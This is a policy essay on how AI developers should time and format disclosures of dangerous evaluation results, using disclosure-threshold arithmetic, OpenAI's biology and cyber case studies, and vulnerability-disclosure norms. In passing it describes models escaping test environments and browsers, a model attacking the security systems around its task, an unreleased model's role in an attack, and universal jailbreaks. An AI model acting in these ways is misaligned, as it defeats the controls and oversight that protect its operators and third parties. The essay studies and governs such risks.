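Five companies have scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, where higher is worse. If none of them publishes, customers assume each has the average score, 50. The companies with 10 and 30 look worse than they are, so they publish. The three silent companies now average 70, which gives the one with 50 a reason to publish too. The remaining two average 80, so the company with 70 publishes. Only the company with 90 is still silent, and customers can infer that its score is the worst.

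The argument fails if customers can't tell whether a silent company has a result. Suppose there are also five companies that never ran the test and whose true scores would average 50. The companies with scores of 10, 30 and 50 still publish. But the silent group now averages about 59, because it consists of the five untested models and the two with scores of 70 and 90. The companies with 70 and 90 would look worse if they published, so they stay silent.

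AI companies skip some tests. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran no evaluations of chemical risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the lack of published chemical scores was not a sign of an alarming result.

Security gives companies another legitimate reason to withhold results, and a company can cite it when the real reason is embarrassment. Readers also need to notice what is missing and consider why. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough of information that others chose to withhold. Customers for AI models seem to make the same mistake. If they assumed the worst about unpublished results, Chinese developers would have had a strong reason to publish safety results for more than 31 of the 857 models that SemiAnalysis counted.

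Publishing less detail when results are worrying could alert the attackers it was meant to keep uninformed. A determined attacker has good reason to compare this year's biology section with last year's and could notice that it is shorter, even if customers do not.

### Deciding the format in advance

A developer can keep a report's length from revealing the result by choosing the format before it runs the test. In the invented example, the company could promise to publish the same four things whether the model scored 40% or 68%: the score, its confidence interval, the experts' average and one redacted question. It would also send an institute the full account of how testers got the best performance.

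The drawback is that reports on safe models would contain less than they could, because the company has to choose a format it would still accept after a bad result. It may also need an exception for an unforeseen discovery, such as a new kind of threat. An institute could confirm that the exception was justified, but readers would still learn from its use that something unusual had happened.

Under STREAM, developers should state what results would have changed their conclusion and, for full credit, say whether they registered this interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. That makes it harder to move a threshold after a model has crossed it. Reed and colleagues found no such concrete statement in the three reports they studied. They accept that companies often weigh many kinds of evidence and can't reduce the decision to a formula, so they recommend publishing an indicative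 set of results that would change the conclusion, which the company may later revise with an explanation.

Explaining omissions would also help. California requires developers to justify redactions, but a company could go further and label each gap as untested, withheld for security or withheld for commercial reasons. If untested areas were labelled, a company with a bad result could not leave it out and appear not to have run the test. The label "withheld for security" could still reveal a dangerous result if companies used it only for bad results, so they have to settle the format before they know the results.

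Attestation by an outside body matters most for whatever remains secret. In a useful statement, that body would say what it saw, whether the public summary matched it, and whether anything missing would change a reader's conclusion. Readers would learn almost nothing from "We reviewed the evaluation." The outside body also needs enough independence to say that a summary is misleading, and evaluators and companies were still negotiating that independence in late 2026. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

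## How certain must a result be, and how soon should it come out?

A company can decide before a test which figures it will publish, but the result may still leave it unsure whether the risk is real. If it waits for proof, people may be harmed in the meantime. If it publishes and the risk turns out not to exist, it may frighten people away from something useful. How sure it needs to be before publishing depends on how bad each mistake would be.

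### A bar for publishing

Let *p* be the probability that the risk is real. Let *B* be the harm that publishing averts if the risk is real, and *C* the harm that publishing causes if it isn't. Publishing averts an expected *pB* and causes an expected (1 − *p*)*C*, so it does more good than harm when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose publishing would avert 9 units of harm if the risk is real (*B*) and cause 1 unit if it is not (*C*). Publishing then does more good than harm, on average, when the probability that the risk is real is above 10%. At 20%, it averts 1.8 units on average and causes 0.8. At 5%, it averts 0.45 and causes 0.95. A company that refused to publish until it was 95% sure would be treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed warning. That is hard to defend when a missed warning could lead to deaths and a false alarm would cause only some worry.

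*B* counts the harm that publishing prevents, which can be tiny even when the danger is enormous. If nobody can act on the result, *B* is close to zero. With *B* at 0.5 and *C* still at 1, the required certainty rises to 67%. More testing wouldn't make such a notice much more useful, but adding advice that readers can follow might. If publishing a true result would also help an attacker, that harm must be subtracted from *B*.

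### The cost of waiting

A company can often run another test before it decides. Suppose the test would settle the question, and let *D* be the harm that an immediate notice would prevent during the wait if the risk is real. Waiting costs an expected *pD* and saves an expected (1 − *p*)*C* in false alarms. The company should therefore publish at once when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

If the nine units of harm build up evenly over nine months, *D* is 1 for a one-month test and the bar is 50%. The bar falls to 25% for a three-month test and back to 10% for a nine-month test. So a decisive test is often worth waiting for if it is quick, but often not if it is slow. Few AI tests are decisive, which is a reason to wait less. If the model is unreleased and securely contained, though, outsiders aren't exposed to it and *D* may be close to zero.

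Nobody has good figures for *B* or *C*. Researchers still disagree about the effects of the antidepressant warnings, despite two decades of data on prescriptions and deaths. If *B* could be anything from 1 to 20 and *C* anything from 1 to 5, the bar could be anywhere from 5% to 83%. The formula is still useful for finding the source of a disagreement, because two people who agree about the evidence may differ only over how much harm a false alarm does.

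A developer's bar is probably higher than society's. If it bears 5% of the harm that silence causes but all the harm from a false alarm, its *B* falls from 9 to 0.45 and its bar rises from 10% to 69%. It may also prefer not to investigate. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites legal scholars' warning that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from documenting risks, since the record might help a plaintiff prove negligence. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports a similar worry from a workshop, that organisations may actively avoid learning about flaws in their AI systems because such flaws attract so much attention.

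### Acting without definitive evidence

OpenAI has twice told the public about a dangerous capability before it was sure the capability existed. On 18 June 2025, the company wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach "High" capability, the level at which a model could give meaningful help to novices with basic training who want to create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI was investing in laboratory studies of novices but didn't wait for them to finish before adding safeguards.

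A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run software, and treated it as High. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model crossed the threshold. It explains that earlier models were already very close to the threshold, and that OpenAI believed further small gains could together take a model past it.

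The test results in the report were mixed:

- On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
- On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than any earlier model but stayed below the median expert's 42%.
- On ten very hard biology questions that SecureBio chose because they relied on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3.
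- Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but its mistakes could still set a semi-experienced user back by months.

OpenAI published these results along with the human scores, an outline of how an attack might happen and a description of its safeguards. It kept a fuller report on the safeguards internal because some details could help attackers. According to Fortune (2025), one staff member thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to classify the model as High without definitive evidence.

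The decision seems right, partly because waiting would have gained little. The trial by Hong and colleagues ran that same summer and didn't settle the question. But publishing a warning is a separate decision from adding safeguards. Unnecessary safeguards would make the model refuse some biologists' legitimate questions, while an unnecessary warning would alarm the public and perhaps attract people who wanted a weapon. A company could reasonably add safeguards at a 5% probability and wait for a higher one before it warned anybody.

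The wording is also vague, since "We do not have definitive evidence" could describe a probability of 5% or 60%. OpenAI used almost the same sentence weeks later for gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5. If every new model gets the same label and the same sentence, readers can't tell when the danger has grown. They would learn more from even a rough range, such as "our staff's estimates ran from 10% to 40%".

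Disclosure came faster in the second case. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. The company had come to that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. The statement defined the threshold and listed precautions, including a pause on internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, but gave no scores. On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

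OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, 25 days after the first statement, and gave some of the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer running the browser. OpenAI held further details for the model report, which came out with the model two days later.

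Publishing in stages kept *C* low because the August statement described no technique that an attacker could copy. The statement gave governments and testers almost four weeks' notice of the release, but it would have been more useful if it had also included advice for everyone else. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told businesses to take old systems offline, which would have been just as sensible in August.

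### Deadlines for software flaws

State laws tie the publication of risk summaries to a model's release. This timing works for risks that begin at release, but not for a model that a company uses only internally. Another rule is to publish after a fix, which causes little delay when the fix is quick. The law firm Burges Salmon describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which under certain conditions let an attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But under this rule, a flaw that can't be fixed would never be made public. The Frontier Model Forum's option of sharing details after a preset period, such as 12 months, avoids this problem.

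Twelve months is long by the standards of computer security. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells the vendor first and publishes only after giving it time to respond. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, allows 90 days. In a trial that began in July 2025, the team also publishes an early notice within about a week of reporting a flaw, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details (Willis, 2025). The notice is mainly for companies that build the vendor's code into their own products and may otherwise be slow to pass on a fix. Google Project Zero was still updating its list of these notices in November 2026.

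Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out similar rules for flaws that its models find in other people's software.

| | First public notice | Time allowed for a fix | Wait after a fix | If there is no fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | About a week after the report, without technical details | 90 days | 30 days if the fix comes before the deadline | Publishes at the deadline |
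| Anthropic | A coded ledger entry only | 90 days, with a possible 14 more; 7 if attackers are already using a critical flaw, with a possible 7 more | Usually 45 days before full technical details | Aims to publish at the deadline |
| Frontier Model Forum (biology tests) | None required | None set | None set | May share more widely after a preset period, such as 12 months |

Disclosure deadlines for software flaws work because the finder and the vendor are different organisations. The vendor knows that somebody else is aware of the flaw and will publish it. A developer that tests its own model is both finder and vendor, so it can extend its own deadline without anyone noticing. A deadline puts pressure on the developer only if an outside body, such as an AI security institute, also has the result.

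Anthropic's ledger is a model for another partial remedy. For each flaw, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can recover the details from the hash, but once the company publishes them, anyone can check that they haven't been changed. A developer could do the same with test results, adding random text so that outsiders couldn't find a short result such as "68%" by trying every number. A hash wouldn't warn anyone, but it would make a bad result harder to hide or rewrite.

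It wouldn't force the developer to reveal the result on time either. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten entries in Anthropic's ledger that were still unrevealed after the 90-day deadline. The maintainers who receive the reports also have limited time. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of fixes for 629, or 12%, though many of the reports were recent.

### When there is nothing to patch

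A 90-day deadline assumes that the vendor can remove the flaw in that time. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked what the equivalent of patching would be for an AI system, and the answer is still unclear. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but stopping a model from helping attackers requires retraining it or adding filters, and either may only make the failure rarer. On OpenAI's set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, leaving 8.5% for other safeguards to catch.

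Sometimes customers are paying for the same skill that creates the risk. The skill that lets Astra attack a browser also lets a defender find the same security hole first, so OpenAI restricts who can use that skill instead of trying to remove it.

Several developers' models may also share a weakness. Researchers sometimes find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request, and it may work on other companies' models too. If one company fixes it and the finder then publishes, users of the other models are exposed. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which describes a system for reporting AI flaws, notes that coordination is particularly hard when a flaw affects several systems. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) also predicted a conflict between the practice of telling the vendor first and the possibility that a researcher will post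 a machine-learning flaw online overnight.

Many AI companies aren't ready to receive reports. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 vendors offered no way to report a flaw. Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now called SpaceXAI, a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons, but their confidentiality agreements have no end date, and Anthropic's covers even flaws it has fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also propose an independent clearing house that would notify every affected developer of a flaw at once. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a parallel process for flaws in models.

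Once a model's weights are public, attackers can keep using the old version regardless of any deadline. Delaying publication can still help other defenders, such as software maintainers who need time to fix the vulnerabilities the model can find. The deadline should then depend on how long those defenders need, whether or not the developer responds.

Open models also make a 12-month delay look risky. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, was about eight months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. If that gap is typical, an attacker could have an uncontrolled model with a given skill before a report on that skill comes out after a 12-month delay. This is only one estimate in one field, and it concerns capabilities, while the Forum's example concerns specific vulnerabilities. But it suggests that anyone setting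 a delay should ask how soon other models will catch up.

No law or standard settles the four cases below. The answers are the author's judgements, and the figures are invented unless they come from a named source.

### An uplift trial with a wide interval

Hong and colleagues' trial left wide uncertainty about how much AI models help novices in the laboratory. Whether such a result is certain enough to publish depends on how large an effect must be to count as the risk. The researchers put the chance of any positive effect at 85.5%. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their estimate implies only about a 14% chance that the models at least double success on a typical task. Both figures exceed a threshold of 10%. If a false alarm were as harmful as a missed warning, the threshold would be 50%, and only the chance of any positive effect would exceed it.

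A developer with a result like this should publish it as uncertain, not as a warning or a reassurance. The public version should give both groups' success rates, the interval, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect and the chance that the true effect crosses the company's threshold. An AI security institute should get the full protocol and the results for each step. If the model is already on sale, a delay of a few weeks is long enough for an outside statistician to check the analysis. If the model is unreleased, publication can wait until launch, but the safeguards should be ready before then.

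If most of the model's help came at one step of the work, the developer should omit it from the public version and tell the people who can make that step harder, such as the companies that sell the materials. If results from a much larger trial were due within a month, the developer should wait for them, because they might replace a vague answer with a clear one.

There are good reasons to publish an inconclusive trial, although some people would keep it private out of a fair worry that headlines will probably get it wrong. If companies publish only their clear results, readers will think the evidence is more decisive than it is, and other researchers can't combine the small trials into a better estimate.

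### A rare harm among hundreds of millions of users

Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users. After an update, the company's classifier suggests that the new version worsens delusions in one user in 100,000 each week. If different people are affected each time, that would be 8,000 more people every week. Staff think there is a 30% chance that the effect is real and a 70% chance that it is a classifier error.

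The company could have clinicians review a sample of conversations in two weeks, or run a fuller study in four. Suppose a false alarm would do as much harm as 10,000 cases, mostly by driving away people whom the chatbot was helping. If the effect is real, waiting four weeks would let 32,000 cases happen, and the bar for publishing at once would be 10,000 / (10,000 + 32,000), or about 24%. The company's 30% is above that, so it shouldn't wait for the fuller study. For the two-week review, *D* is 16,000 and the bar is about 38%, so that review is worth the wait. (Both sums treat each review as decisive and assume that a notice would prevent every case, which is generous.)

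The company should therefore go back to the old version immediately, if it can, and publish after two weeks unless the review clears the update. Going back makes the notice less urgent because new cases should stop, but users already affected and their families still need to know. The notice should appear in the app as well as on a website. It should give the rate and the number of people, compare both with the previous version, and list the signs to look for and places to get help. The company should tell crisis lines a day or two earlier so they can prepare.

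If the old version had the same rate, the problem might not come from the update, or from the chatbot at all. The figure would then belong in a regular report, without an alert. Reasonable people will disagree most about the 10,000. Psychiatrists might put it far higher if they have seen patients lose a source of support, or far lower if they have treated patients with delusions fed by a chatbot.

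### A rare unauthorised action by an unreleased model

In this case, a model under development breaks out of its test environment in 3 of 10,000 runs. With so few events, the true rate could be from about one in 16,000 to one in 1,100. Although only people at the company can use the model, it may be able to reach people outside.

If the model touched anybody else's systems, the company should tell the owner the same day. It should give the records to a government institute within a week. Within a month, it should publish a short account of what happened, how many times and in how many runs, and what the company changed. The account needn't name the model. Technical details can wait until the company has improved its controls, but for no more than 90 days, and the institute should know about that limit.

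A rule that delays publication until a model's release could miss such a case, because the model may never be released or have a model report. According to Fortune (2026), one of the models that played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face was an unreleased OpenAI model that the company hasn't publicly named and has since deactivated.

The number of runs matters even when a test finds no bad behavior. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built simulated tests of whether a model would attack the security systems around a very hard task when it was supposed to be solving the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and that Astra never did. Astra's result would be far more reassuring if it came from 10,000 runs than if it came from 100.

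If the environment was a complete simulation with no route to real systems, the public account could wait for the model report. If the model escaped through a flaw in software that other developers also use, those developers should be told within hours. The main disagreement is over how often to publish such accounts. Frequent reports of odd behaviour in training runs may lead readers to ignore them, and may tempt companies to run easier tests. A regular digest would reduce the first problem, but only a requirement on every developer would do much to reduce the second.

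### A dangerous capability in an openly released model

A public institute finds that a model whose weights anyone can download is good at breaking into ordinary business networks. The institute is 60% confident that this result from its test range would hold for real companies. The developer can't withdraw the model, so waiting for a fix would achieve nothing.

The institute should name the model and publish the headline result within about a month, together with advice for businesses. During that month, it should give those who can reduce the damage, such as software maintainers, security companies and the websites that host the model, enough detail to act. It should keep the prompts and extra training that produced the best performance private, with no automatic release date, because copies of the model will work as well in a year as they do now. The institute could review that decision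 every few months and publish the method once newer models make it irrelevant.

If the developer found the capability before release, it should instead keep the weights private and tell an institute. If the institute found it within hours of release, it might still limit the number of copies by asking the hosts to take the model down before saying anything publicly. If the capability appeared only after expensive training that few attackers could repeat, the public notice should include this, because the immediate danger would be smaller.

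Deciding whether to name the model is the hardest part, because naming it also tells attackers which one to download. But businesses that use the model in their products need to know, and skilled attackers can compare open models themselves. Giving defenders a month's head start is a compromise between these concerns, and someone who thought most attackers wouldn't bother to compare models would make it longer.
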